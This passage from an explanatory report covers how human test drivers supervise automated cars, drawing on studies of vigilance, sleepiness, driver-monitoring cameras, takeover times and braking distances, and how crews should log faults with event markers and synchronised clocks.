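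The monitor's picture of the situation also includes what they expect the car to do. Favaro and colleagues cite *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable system on a test track until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the drivers had been told about the system's limitations beforehand. Favaro and colleagues conclude that a measure of engagement should include whether the driver understands the need to act, as well as where the driver is looking.

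### From an hour's experiment to a day's work

The experiments are much shorter than the job.

| Study | Setting | Length of one session | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth | Laboratory | 2 hours | Signals noticed |
| Greenlee and colleagues | Simulator | 40 minutes | Hazards noticed, reaction time |
| Flynn-Evans and colleagues | Simulator | 48 minutes | Sleepiness, reaction time |
| Figalová and colleagues | Test track | 17 minutes | Workload, sleepiness, brain activity |
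| Cockram and colleagues | Test track | About 55 minutes | Sleepiness, behaviour on video |
| Nkusi and colleagues | Simulator | 25 minutes, five times | Trust, gaze, response to failures |
| *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* | Public roads | 60 miles on average | Response to reminders |

The controlled driving experiments all end before a test driver on the two-hour baseline would take the first break, and an eight-hour day is ten times as long as the NASA drives. These experiments can't show how well a monitor watches in the seventh hour of the third day, and their curves can't simply be extended. If detection fell by 30% every 40 minutes, a monitor would detect almost nothing by the evening, but Mackworth's watchers declined early and then levelled off. Sleepiness might instead build up over several days of short nights.

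The simulator and test-track participants were also ordinary drivers, mostly new to the system. Test drivers have passed a selection process, know the car's faults, expect it to fail and could lose their jobs for picking up a phone. These differences should reduce complacency above all, because it depends on what the driver believes about the car.

There is less reason to expect training to prevent sleepiness or the vigilance decrement, because neither depends on a mistaken belief. Favaro and colleagues point to research on airline pilots, who have shown microsleeps (very brief involuntary sleeps) during passive monitoring despite extensive training. Because a better prototype gives its driver less to do, they also question industry guidance that test drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. Waymo has records that could settle much of this, but its framework contains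 no figures on how often its trained drivers become drowsy.

Novelty and danger counteract the decline in attention. A newcomer on the first day may watch more closely than a test driver in the second year, and a real motorway is more frightening than a simulator. Laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how much a particular driver's attention will decline, though most drivers' attention probably does decline.

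### Breaks and swaps

Some of the oldest evidence on staying attentive supports taking breaks. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of his clock test with half an hour of rest largely avoided the decline. A lone test driver can't work like that, but two could halve their usual stint and swap every hour. They would need a safe place to stop for each swap, and a driver who reads displays in the other seat isn't resting.

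A break helps most against tiredness that comes from the task itself. Favaro and colleagues distinguish this from internal fatigue, which mostly comes from poor sleep, and find that the two can add up. A fifteen-minute break will not make up for a night with only five hours' sleep, so on a trip of several days, sleeping enough matters as much as taking scheduled breaks.

Waymo's adaptive schedules also let the company offer a break if a camera or a series of slow responses suggests drowsiness, and an employer can give a tired driver work off the road. This works only if the driver loses nothing by accepting, because a driver who expects a penalty will hide the tiredness.

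Music is a simpler remedy. In the third NASA group, people listened to a playlist of their choice on both drives, and supervising no longer led to more lapses than driving by hand. They still felt sleepier after supervising, and their slow eye movements still averaged 5.8 when supervising, against 0.8 when driving by hand. Music may have kept them responsive while they were drifting towards sleep, but the evidence for this comes from comparing separate groups, so other differences between the people in them may have contributed.

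### A second person

A companion can help a monitor stay awake and may also notice when the monitor has fallen asleep, though the evidence for the second benefit is weaker. Cockram and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Bier and colleagues in which having a co-driver or playing a trivia game linked to the drive delayed the onset of fatigue compared with a control group.

Waymo's experience casts doubt on relying on a co-driver to notice fatigue. Favaro and colleagues explain that a co-driver sits beside the test driver, facing forward, and can't see the driver's face properly. The co-driver may also be busy with other tasks and miss small signs that build up slowly. In listening sessions, Waymo's test drivers said they took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report one they liked. Some timed their extra breaks to suit the other person. Others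 assumed all was well until the colleague spoke up, which left nobody clearly responsible for noticing fatigue.

These accounts come from one company and include no numbers, but the reasons would apply to most crews. A couple sharing the driving on a holiday would presumably find it just as awkward to tell each other to stop. It is easier if they agree beforehand that either can call for a break without giving a reason.

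### Talking about the road

Talking can give the monitor something to do while leaving their eyes free. In Waymo's scheme, test drivers comment aloud on the drive, name objects or rate how well the car is driving. If a driver has been inactive for a while, the car asks a question about current road conditions, and the driver answers by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. If the driver misses the question, the car may ask another, and after a second miss support staff may be brought in. Waymo varies the timing so that experienced drivers can't predict the questions, and drivers must be free to ignore any of them when they need to focus on the road.

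Cockram and colleagues tested a more conversational version on a track in Australia. Forty people rode in a Renault prototype running at Level 3 for about 55 minutes, at up to 50 km/h. After half an hour with videos and several takeovers, they rode seven dull laps of three minutes each. On the sixth lap, a voice assistant built on GPT-4 talked to 25 of them for two minutes and asked what they could see around the car. Afterwards, those 25 rated themselves less sleepy than before, and less sleepy than the 15 who rode without the assistant.

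The participants gave those ratings about a minute after the conversation ended, so the result shows that a chat can wake someone up, but not for how long. Favaro and colleagues cite earlier research that found the benefit of such tasks is short-lived. The ratings also don't show whether anyone watched the road better, because the Karolinska scale does not directly measure visual attention or awareness of the situation (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*). Some of the Australian participants felt that the assistant made it harder to concentrate on the road.

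Repeated prompts may do more. In an earlier simulator study by Mahajan and colleagues, summarised by Cockram and colleagues, a recorded voice spoke every three minutes during a 30-minute drive. People who heard it were less sleepy and had no microsleeps, and in a follow-up they were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully. For a monitor, the content of the talk probably matters too. Describing a van that is about to pull out keeps attention on the traffic, while an absorbing conversation about football may keep a person awake but take their mind off the road. Commentary on the traffic fits the industry's rule that a test crew should talk only about the safe operation of the car.

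### Noticing one's own lapses

Training courses for test drivers include practice in noticing when attention slips, and Waymo reinforces this with a short survey. When drivers start or resume supervising, they rate their sleepiness over the past five minutes on the Karolinska scale. A score of six ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher is a reason to take an extra break and then repeat the survey. The company advises employers not to judge performance by the scores, since that would encourage drivers to overstate their alertness.

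The evidence for this measure is limited. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that vigilance can fall well before a person feels or looks sleepy, and that most research on such methods concerns tasks other than supervising advanced automation. A survey also depends on monitors reporting something they may not have noticed. It should work better against sleepiness, which people can often feel, than against complacency, which feels like justified confidence.

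A question with a checkable answer would be a better test. For example, a monitor could try to say what is behind the car before looking in the mirror, and treat a wrong answer as a reason to stop soon. This takes a second or two and needs no equipment, but nobody seems to have measured whether it prevents missed faults on long drives.

### How a camera judges attention

A driver monitoring system uses cameras or sensors to judge whether a person is attentive, and warns them if they aren't. A camera facing the driver can track their eyes, eyelids and head position, and sensors in the steering wheel can detect their hands. In a car without automation, software can also infer drowsiness from poor lane keeping, but this method doesn't work when the car steers itself.

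*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that infers what the driver has seen from the direction of the head alone. An infrared camera locates the outer corners of the driver's eyes and the angles of the jaw, and the software uses these four points to calculate which way the head is turned. The car's outward-facing cameras and laser scanner locate vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side. If the head points at one of them, the software assumes that the driver has seen it, but it gives half as much credit for objects at the edge of the field of vision.

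Seven people acting as test drivers made 25 laps of a route in Sydney, and software classed their attention at a busy junction as low on ten laps. Attention tended to fall as they grew used to the car. But the software created its two attention classes by grouping similar laps, without an independent test of what the drivers noticed. The method also misses glances made with the eyes alone, loses track of the head when it turns too far, and doesn't account for drowsiness.

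Systems in production cars increasingly track the driver's eyes. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers newly approved driver-assistance systems in countries that apply it, requires them to monitor the driver's gaze, with head position as a fallback. It allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel as long as they are watching the road. Older systems typically checked only for hands on the wheel, and many are still in use. A report from the German car industry association VDA found that drivers who could let go of the wheel while a camera followed their gaze watched the road at least as much as drivers who had to hold it, so hands on the wheel are weak evidence of attention.

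The thresholds allow considerable inattention. The simulated system in the experiment by Nkusi and colleagues warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a stretch, following the UN regulation, or for ten seconds in total within any 30, following the safety-rating programme Euro NCAP. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. A driver who looked at a phone for three seconds out of every ten would look away for only nine seconds in any 30 and never set off a warning.

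A gaze threshold cannot detect a person who looks at the road without taking it in. The drivers who crashed on the Victor test track while looking straight at the object would have appeared attentive on camera. A camera can detect some drowsy people by their drooping eyelids, but a complacent or daydreaming monitor may look exactly like a careful one.

### What false alarms cost

Tighter thresholds would catch more lapses but also produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor is inattentive for 2% of the minutes in an eight-hour day, and a camera detects nine in ten of those minutes but also wrongly flags one attentive minute in twenty. The camera will give about nine correct warnings and 24 false ones. Nearly three in four warnings will be wrong because the monitor is attentive most of the time.

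The preface to the special issue describes a test of four algorithms that used glances and data such as speed and steering to detect distraction. When the driver was not distracted, the algorithms were right only about half of the time. Under heavy distraction, the accuracy of one fell to 30%.

A monitor who hears two dozen false warnings a day is likely to stop taking them seriously or to learn which posture prevents them. Each warning also distracts the monitor, and one that sounds during a check over the shoulder for a fast car interrupts the behaviour it should encourage.

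Waymo reduces the problem by having people check the camera's judgement. When the automatic system detects fatigue, it immediately alerts the test driver, for example with a tone, a flashing light and a vibrating seat, and sends the video to several trained raters elsewhere. The raters independently score drowsiness on a five-level scale. Closing the eyes for two seconds or longer is a sign of level four, and closing them for more than four seconds is a sign of level five. Raters also score routine video from other drivers and don't know which clips the system has flagged, so the flag can't bias their scores. A supervisor then calls the driver, suggests a break or, in serious cases, has someone fetch the car. This takes staff and a data connection, and the connection may not always be available on a long route through empty country.

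Private owners have only the automatic warning. In July 2026, the European Union began requiring new cars to have a camera that watches the driver's face and warns of distraction (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*). The rule applies whether or not the car has driver assistance. It does not cover cars already on the road, so an owner on a long drive in an older car may still have a system that checks only for hands on the wheel.

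## Deciding when to take over

A monitor who is watching the road still has to judge whether the car is making a mistake and act while there is room to correct it. This often takes about three seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels nearly 100 metres.

### The steps of an intervention

When the test car in the earlier example followed a worn marking towards an exit, the test driver had to notice the drift, recognise that it was an error and not a deliberate manoeuvre, decide to override it, turn the wheel, and then stabilise the car by holding it steady and fitting back into the traffic. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence for drivers who respond to a takeover request.

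Inattention mainly delays the monitor in noticing that the car is drifting. A monitor who notices at once may still mistake the drift for a lane change, or recognize it but wait for the car to correct itself. A monitor who decides to take over soon enough may turn the wheel too hard.

In practice the steps overlap. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using Level 2 systems on ordinary drives, and analysed 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The switch-off time in a car's log is therefore a good guide to when the driver acted, but it doesn't show when the danger ended.

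### Requests, planned handovers and silent faults

The sound of a takeover request draws the monitor's attention and signals that they should take over, so they only have to decide how. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, compared drivers who met the same obstacle on a test track with and without a request beforehand. A notable number of those supervising a Level 2 system crashed, but nobody did when an automated system had issued a request before the obstacle appeared.

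In a planned handover, the crew knows that the car will reach its operating limits, for example at a motorway exit, and can choose where to switch to manual driving. A straight stretch with no vehicle close by is best. Pipkorn found that for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over, drivers looked at the road less than in ordinary driving, partly because they were looking at the instruments. At 70 mph, a car travels about 470 metres in 15 seconds, so the handover should take place at least half a kilometre before the exit.

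When a fault is silent, the car doesn't help the monitor with any of the steps. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 43% of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those approaches, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings could not show which component was at fault.

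### How long a takeover takes

The broadest evidence comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who combined 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same studies show what made people faster or slower:

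| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 s slower |
| Getting a takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Having a longer time available | 1.35 s slower |

A test driver has practised taking over and isn't holding a phone, but gets no request to take over when a fault triggers no warning. The average take-over time for Level 2 systems was 2.14 seconds, although only 62 of the 520 results came from those systems. People took over faster in urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds when a collision was imminent and 3.95 seconds when there was no hurry.

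An average take-over time does not show how slowly some drivers respond. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people either monitor a simulated car or read a newspaper until it asked them to take over. At 70 mph, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Because they were under no time pressure, the slowest time is weak evidence of what people can do in an emergency, but it does show how long a driver may leave a request unanswered when nothing seems wrong.

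Takeover times in real cars may be shorter. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars. Averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

Differences in method may explain part of that gap. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) tested 14 people in a real car on a closed track. Putting their hands on the wheel was enough to switch the system off, so the recorded time could end before they had steered or braked.

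Their takeover requests also came only 30 seconds after the automation started. Zhang and colleagues could not include the length of the automated drive in their analysis because many studies did not report it. Planners therefore have hardly any figures for a monitor in the fifth hour of a drive, though they have good ones for fresh drivers.

### Why a fast reaction can be a poor takeover

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, before the driver has the car under steady control. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little time respond quickly but tend to overreact. Eriksson warned in the university's account that drivers under time pressure may swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly, which endangers other people if there was no emergency.

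Drivers seem to need longer to use the controls well than to reach them. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the total times that earlier studies recommended giving drivers. On average, takeover took 2.65 seconds and left 6 seconds for the manoeuvre. If the car gives much more time than that, drivers may dismiss the request as a false alarm.

Wang and Zhou measured what happened after the takeover using time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 of their cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the switch-off was below the lowest in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

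These figures don't mean that the drivers made matters worse, because time to collision can keep falling even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. For a gap *s* and a closing speed *c*, steady braking of *c*²/2*s* relative to the vehicle ahead is just enough to avoid contact, but time to collision starts to rise only when braking exceeds *c*²/*s*, twice as much. If a car is closing at 10 m/s on a lorry 30 metres ahead, braking at 1.7 m/s² barely prevents a collision, and time to collision falls at first unless the driver brakes harder than 3.3 m/s². Still, if the danger often peaks after the takeover, a monitor who waits until a situation looks critical will probably take over too late.

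### Expecting the car to act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which 76 drivers supervised a car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. A person in the back seat controlled the car, so it appeared to drive very reliably. The vehicle in front then swerved aside to reveal a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the drivers hit the obstacle.

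In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the videos to time each stage of the drivers' response. The obstacle had been briefly visible from about 200 metres, and drivers typically showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching it. Drivers who later reported high trust in the car were no slower to show surprise than those who reported low trust, but they were slower to steer. The median high-trust driver steered 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, about 21 metres away, and the median low-trust driver steered 1.9 seconds before, about 37 metres away.

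All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 high-trust drivers. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and nearly half never steered. Requiring hands on the wheel did not help, as 9 of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Explanation did not prevent the crashes either, although 60 of the 76 drivers had received classroom training that covered objects in the lane.

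The drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced their answers. Still, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, and the late steering on the videos is consistent with that. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving under daytime and after dark lighting conditions* found that people in a simulator also responded to hazards later, and with less time to collision, with the automation on than when they drove by hand.

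Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on looming, the growth of an object in the driver's view as it gets closer. A person driving the car brakes when something looms faster than expected, but a monitor who expects the car to brake tolerates more looming because it seems consistent with the car's planned braking.

Using data from ordinary roads, Wang and Zhou modelled how people brake after a takeover and compared this with how the car had approached the vehicle ahead beforehand. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted for a human driver. The comparison only slightly improved predictions of takeovers, but it suggests that people judge the car's braking against their own. A monitor who has watched the car brake late and safely many times may gradually stop doing so.

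### How long the monitor can wait

Suppose a car at 70 mph (31.3 m/s) is approaching a stationary queue and doesn't slow down. During an average takeover of 2.7 seconds, it travels about 85 metres. Hard braking on a dry road, at 6 m/s², takes another 82 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). The monitor must therefore start to take over at least 167 metres from the queue, which is 5.3 seconds away at that speed.

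The result depends heavily on the takeover time:

| Takeover time | Where the figure comes from | Distance before braking | Total, to the nearest 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Average for four manufacturers' cars | 36 m | 120 m |
| 2.72 s | Average across 129 studies | 85 m | 170 m |
| 6.7 s | Slowest in a simulated or track test with 10 s available | 210 m | 290 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried test | 804 m | 890 m |

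For the slow case, 6.7 seconds is a more useful figure than 25 seconds, because few monitors would take 25 seconds with a queue in view. Liang and colleagues cite the 6.7-second figure from an experiment by Melcher and colleagues.

Many drivers also brake less hard than the example assumes. When Wang and Zhou's drivers took over during a rapid approach, their median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s² in the first three seconds. Some did not need to stop, so gentler braking may have been enough. A monitor who braked at that rate for a stationary queue would need over 230 metres in all to stop.

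A monitor who wants to give the car a chance to correct itself has to compare the distance at which the car would normally start braking with the distance at which the monitor must start taking over. A car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², has to begin 245 metres from the queue, while the monitor must start taking over by 167 metres. The monitor therefore has 78 metres, or 2.5 seconds, to see whether the car is slowing.

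If the car normally brakes at 3 m/s², it doesn't need to begin until 163 metres from the queue. That is already past the monitor's limit, so waiting to see whether it brakes would be too late for an average takeover. In general, the time available for waiting is

*w* = *v*/2*a*₁ − *v*/2*a*₂ − *t*

where *v* is the speed, *a*₁ the car's usual deceleration, *a*₂ the monitor's deceleration and *t* the takeover time. A negative result means that the monitor has to act before the car would normally brake.

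Preparation makes the most difference. A monitor whose foot is already over the brake and who needs only 1.14 seconds to take over can wait about 4 seconds for the gentle car and 1.5 seconds for the other. A monitor who needs 6.7 seconds has no time to wait for either.

A monitor who takes over at any of these limits stops the car with its bumper touching the queue. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a set rate. At 70 mph, the car covers the 82 metres allowed for braking in only 2.6 seconds. Allowing 4 seconds moves the monitor's limit back to 210 metres and cuts the time the monitor can wait for the gentle car to about one second. Steering round the queue might take less room, but only if the monitor already knows that the next lane is free.

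### Acting early or late

Developers can tell test drivers to take over well before the last safe moment or close to it. Acting early protects other road users and leaves time for a slow takeover. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium leans towards acting early and wants training to help test drivers recognise possible errors and take control before conditions become unsafe.

Taking over early prevents the engineers from seeing what the system would have done. If the test driver brakes 250 metres from a queue of traffic, the engineers can't tell from the drive alone whether the software had missed the queue or was about to brake. They may spend a week investigating a fault that did not exist. Replaying the scene in simulation can answer part of the question.

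Taking over late gives engineers more of the car's own behaviour to study, including how well it recovers from a poor start. It also avoids counting a driving style as a fault merely because it is unfamiliar. However, waiting puts the public at risk, and the risk grows as the test driver gets used to the car correcting itself. If the car does so in the first 99 of 100 worrying approaches, a driver who has waited every time has good reason to expect another correction on the hundredth, much like the drivers who hit the bag.

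The case for taking over early is stronger in tests on public roads. Engineers can restage many of the scenes that an early takeover cuts short on a closed course, where a test driver can safely wait longer. They will still lose some information permanently, because a rare mix of traffic, light and road markings is hard to reproduce.

The monitor should take over early, but not at every surprise, because a needless takeover can cause a crash. *Do you trust me?* (2023) reviews simulator studies in which drivers interrupted a car that was already avoiding a hazard correctly. Drivers who took over during an emergency lane change tended to leave the lane or hit the obstacle. Those who took over during emergency braking often braked too hard or changed lanes unnecessarily. The researchers had required the drivers to intervene, so these results show how badly such takeovers can go but don't measure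 how often people attempt them.

In another simulator study, where drivers could choose whether to intervene, between 15.7% and 25.5% did so while the car was braking for a vehicle that had cut in. In the track experiment in *Do you trust me?*, a car travelling at 45 mph braked or swerved for a cardboard box, and only two of 34 people intervened, both safely. The participants knew they did not have to watch the road, though, and a test driver who expects faults may be quicker to intervene. Once the car has begun a sensible evasive manoeuvre, the monitor should usually let it finish.

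Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were attempts to make the car drive more to the driver's taste. An owner can do this harmlessly, but a test driver who does it fills the record with interventions that look like faults.

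Some takeovers are accidental. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described switching the system off while nudging the wheel to prove their hands were on it. One added that when the car jerks the wheel, hands resting on it can switch the system off.

### Rules set in advance

A crew can settle some decisions before the trip. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, drivers were told in general terms to intervene when needed, so they had to judge in three seconds whether the car would act. With a rule that has a fixed trigger, the monitor doesn't have to predict the car's behaviour. The experiment did not test such rules, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

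The simplest rule is a minimum gap. For example, the monitor takes over if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below two seconds and is still shrinking. At 70 mph, two seconds is 63 metres, which is enough for an average takeover and hard braking if the vehicle ahead is travelling at a steady 35 mph or more. Slower or stationary traffic requires a longer distance, such as the 210 metres calculated above.

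At a red light, the rule can combine speed and distance. A car at 30 mph that brakes gently has to start 45 metres from the stop line. If it doesn't, and the monitor takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond, hard braking will stop the car 6 or 7 metres past the line. A monitor who already has a foot over the brake and responds in 1.14 seconds needs only 30 metres to stop. A workable rule is to keep a foot over the brake on the approach to every red light and press it if the car is still doing 30 mph at 35 metres from the line.

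If a person is in the car's path or about to step into it, the monitor should brake immediately unless the car is already slowing firmly. This will cause some needless stops, and the engineers will lose some data about how the car responds to pedestrians, but hitting someone would be far worse.

With these rules, the engineers make the judgement at the planning stage, when they have time to calculate distances and look up how the car usually brakes. Applying the rules still takes skill, because few people can judge 35 metres accurately from a moving car. The crew can use a lamp post to mark the spot on a test route they drive every day, but on a drive across a continent the monitor has to estimate, so the trigger distances should be longer.

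### Four hard cases

In the first case, the car brakes hard for a shadow at 70 mph with a truck 30 metres behind at the same speed. If the car slows at 6 m/s² and the truck doesn't brake, the gap shrinks by about 4 metres in 1.14 seconds and 22 metres in 2.7 seconds, so an average takeover would come almost too late. The remedy is to press the accelerator, but only if the monitor can see that the road ahead is clear, since the car may have detected something the monitor missed. If there is any doubt, it is safer to let the car brake, because the truck driver can brake too. A monitor who knows that the car may brake for bridge shadows, and has seen the truck in the mirror, can avoid the problem by driving by hand until they have passed the bridge.

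Roadworks leave less room on each side of the car. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a temporary lane 3 metres wide has 55 centimetres on each side. If it begins to follow the old markings and drifts at 30 centimetres a second, it reaches the edge of the lane in 1.8 seconds, sooner than an average driver takes over, so waiting for the drift to become obvious is unwise. Unless the roadworks are the purpose of the test, the monitor should treat them as a planned handover and take the wheel before the first cone. If they are the purpose, the test driver needs both hands on the wheel and should correct any movement towards the cones at once.

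A hesitant merge is harder, because both waiting and stopping are dangerous. Suppose the car hesitates at 40 mph on a slip road while the traffic is doing 60 mph. Taking over uses about 49 metres, and accelerating to 60 mph at 2 m/s² uses another 100, so the monitor has to decide with at least 150 metres of slip road left. Stopping takes about 75 metres, including the takeover. Between 150 and 75 metres from the end, the monitor can still stop but can no longer reach the speed of the traffic, and a sudden burst of acceleration may be worse than the car's hesitation. The crew can agree in advance that the test driver will take over if the car hasn't picked a gap and begun to match the traffic's speed with 150 metres to go.

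Finally, the car may take a wrong turn into a quiet side street when the route goes straight on. The turn is legal, the street is empty and the detour adds three minutes. The monitor may want to correct the error, but pulling the wheel back halfway through the turn could put the car in front of traffic that has already adjusted to it. The monitor should let the car complete the turn, check that the new street is within the car's operating limits, and have the error noted. If the turn would take the car the wrong way down a one-way street, or someone is crossing, the monitor should brake before the car enters the street.

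## Recording faults during the drive

A wrong turn made smoothly and at a legal speed can look like ordinary driving in the car's data. A test trip therefore needs both the car's automatic record and one made by the crew.

### The car's log and the crew's notes

The log of a test car usually contains the sensor data, the objects the software detected, the path it chose, and the steering and braking that followed. It also contains the software version, every switch between automated and manual driving, the test driver's use of the wheel and pedals, and any fault the system detected in itself, such as a blocked camera. It may also cover the test driver's attention, because the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants developers to record the driver's state as well as monitor it.

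The crew's notes record whether a manoeuvre was wrong, why the test driver intervened, and how other people on the road reacted, all of which the car's data lack. A test driver may press the brake because a cyclist looked about to swerve, because the car felt too fast, or by accident, and the brake signal looks much the same each time. The consortium also wants the crew to report after each trip on traffic, pedestrians and cyclists, roadworks and the state of the road.

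The car's recorded signals may omit a vehicle in plain view, as Wang and Zhou's videos showed. A developer that saves only the list of detected objects may therefore lose the evidence of a silent fault, so it needs to save the raw camera pictures as well.

### Marking the moment

An event marker is a time stamp that flags part of the recording for later review. The quickest way for the test driver to set one is to press a button within reach, which takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require looking away from the road. The marker gives the engineers a time but no explanation. After an intervention, the test driver should steady the car before pressing the button.

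A test driver can describe a fault aloud in a few words. "Braked, nothing there, van close behind" takes about three seconds to say, and the driver can keep watching the road. Speaking still takes some attention, so the driver should describe what happened and leave the cause for later.

Typed notes can hold far more detail, but while the co-driver writes them, only one person is watching the road, just after the car has made an error. The co-driver can limit this by setting a marker at once and typing the rest when the road is quiet.

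Dictating at the next stop takes no attention from the road, but on the consortium's two-hour baseline an event may be nearly two hours old by then. The consortium expects crews to use breaks partly to discuss problems from the drive, which shortens their rest. Six markers at two minutes each take 12 minutes of a 15-minute break, so a crew with a long list should extend the stop.

Software can also set markers, for example when the car brakes hard or the test driver turns the wheel suddenly. Automatic triggers work even when the human monitor is tired, but they flag a correct emergency stop for a child and miss a slow drift into the wrong lane. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle makers and their suppliers, call sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed data over several months. They wanted a reliable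 sign of a crash, but a developer looking for faults can accept more false triggers if someone has time to sort them.

Sorting the recorded data is a burden. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Review on Advanced Autonomous Driving Data Acquisition and Storage Technology*, conclude that existing methods produce noisy, redundant, low-quality data. They describe an alternative based on Tesla's "shadow mode", in which the software runs in the background while a person drives, so that engineers can compare its choices with the driver's. A disagreement between the two is a more specific trigger for recording than hard braking, although sometimes the driver is wrong.

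### Saving the seconds before a marker

A fault has already begun by the time anyone sets a marker, so cars keep recent data in a rolling buffer, memory in which the newest data continually overwrite the oldest. When someone sets a marker, the car copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for a while.

If a test car produces one gigabyte of data a second, a ten-hour day would produce 36 terabytes. Saving only one minute around each of 30 markers would reduce that to 1.8 terabytes. A developer that keeps all the data still needs the markers to find the relevant moments.

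The buffer has to be longer when a person triggers the recording than when a crash sensor does. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), recommended practice J3197, advises recording five seconds before an event, because SAE found no evidence that a longer recording would change the outcome of any crash analysis. That works when a sensor detects the moment of impact. A test driver needs on average 2.7 seconds to take over and about 6 more to complete the manoeuvre. If the driver presses the button once the car is steady, almost 9 seconds have passed since the need to act arose, and a five-second buffer would contain only the recovery.

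Thirty seconds of recording would cover the fault and the approach to it in most such cases. A slower fault, such as a gradual move towards the wrong exit lane, may need a minute or more. If the test driver presses the button late, saying "about a minute ago" helps the engineers find the right part of the recording, but only if the car still has it.

### Making the clocks agree

The car, the dashcam and the co-driver's laptop may each have their own clock. At 110 km/h, a one-second difference between clocks puts a note 31 metres from the right place, and a 20-second difference can put it at the wrong bridge. Even two accurate clocks can differ, because GPS time runs 18 seconds ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the usual international reference. On a drive across the United States, a phone may also adjust to each new time zone while the laptop stays on the old one.

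The crew should use UTC throughout. At the start of each shift, the test driver can press the marker while the co-driver reads the laptop's time aloud near the dashcam. This links all three clocks in one recording. Repeating it at the end of the day shows any drift. If the laptop was 12 seconds slow in the morning and 14 in the evening, the engineers can add about 13 seconds to the time on a midday note.

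Recordings from crash recorders in ordinary cars are harder to match with other records. The data covered by UN Regulation No. 160 does not include the date, time or location of the event, so an investigator has to use other evidence to establish which crash a recording belongs to.

### What a usable entry contains

Suppose the car brakes on a motorway for no visible reason, and a tired crew member writes, "Phantom braking again near a bridge around two, took over, scary." The table compares that note with a complete entry for the same event.

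| Field | Complete entry | Poor entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13:07:32 UTC at the co-driver's marker; braking began about 4 s earlier | "Around two" |
| Place | Northbound, km 41.6, middle lane of three, 150 m before a bridge | "Near a bridge" |
| Software version | 4.2.1, unchanged since departure | Not given |
| Mode | Automated driving on before, during and after | Not given |
| Conditions | Dry, sunny, light traffic; bridge shadow across all lanes | Not given |
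| What the car did | Braked from 110 to about 78 km/h in 2 s, without a warning | "Phantom braking again" |
| What it should have done | Held 110 km/h, as the lane was clear for at least 200 m | Not given |
| Action taken | Test driver pressed the accelerator until the car was back at 110 km/h | "Took over" |
| Consequence | Van behind braked and came within roughly 25 m; no contact | "Scary" |
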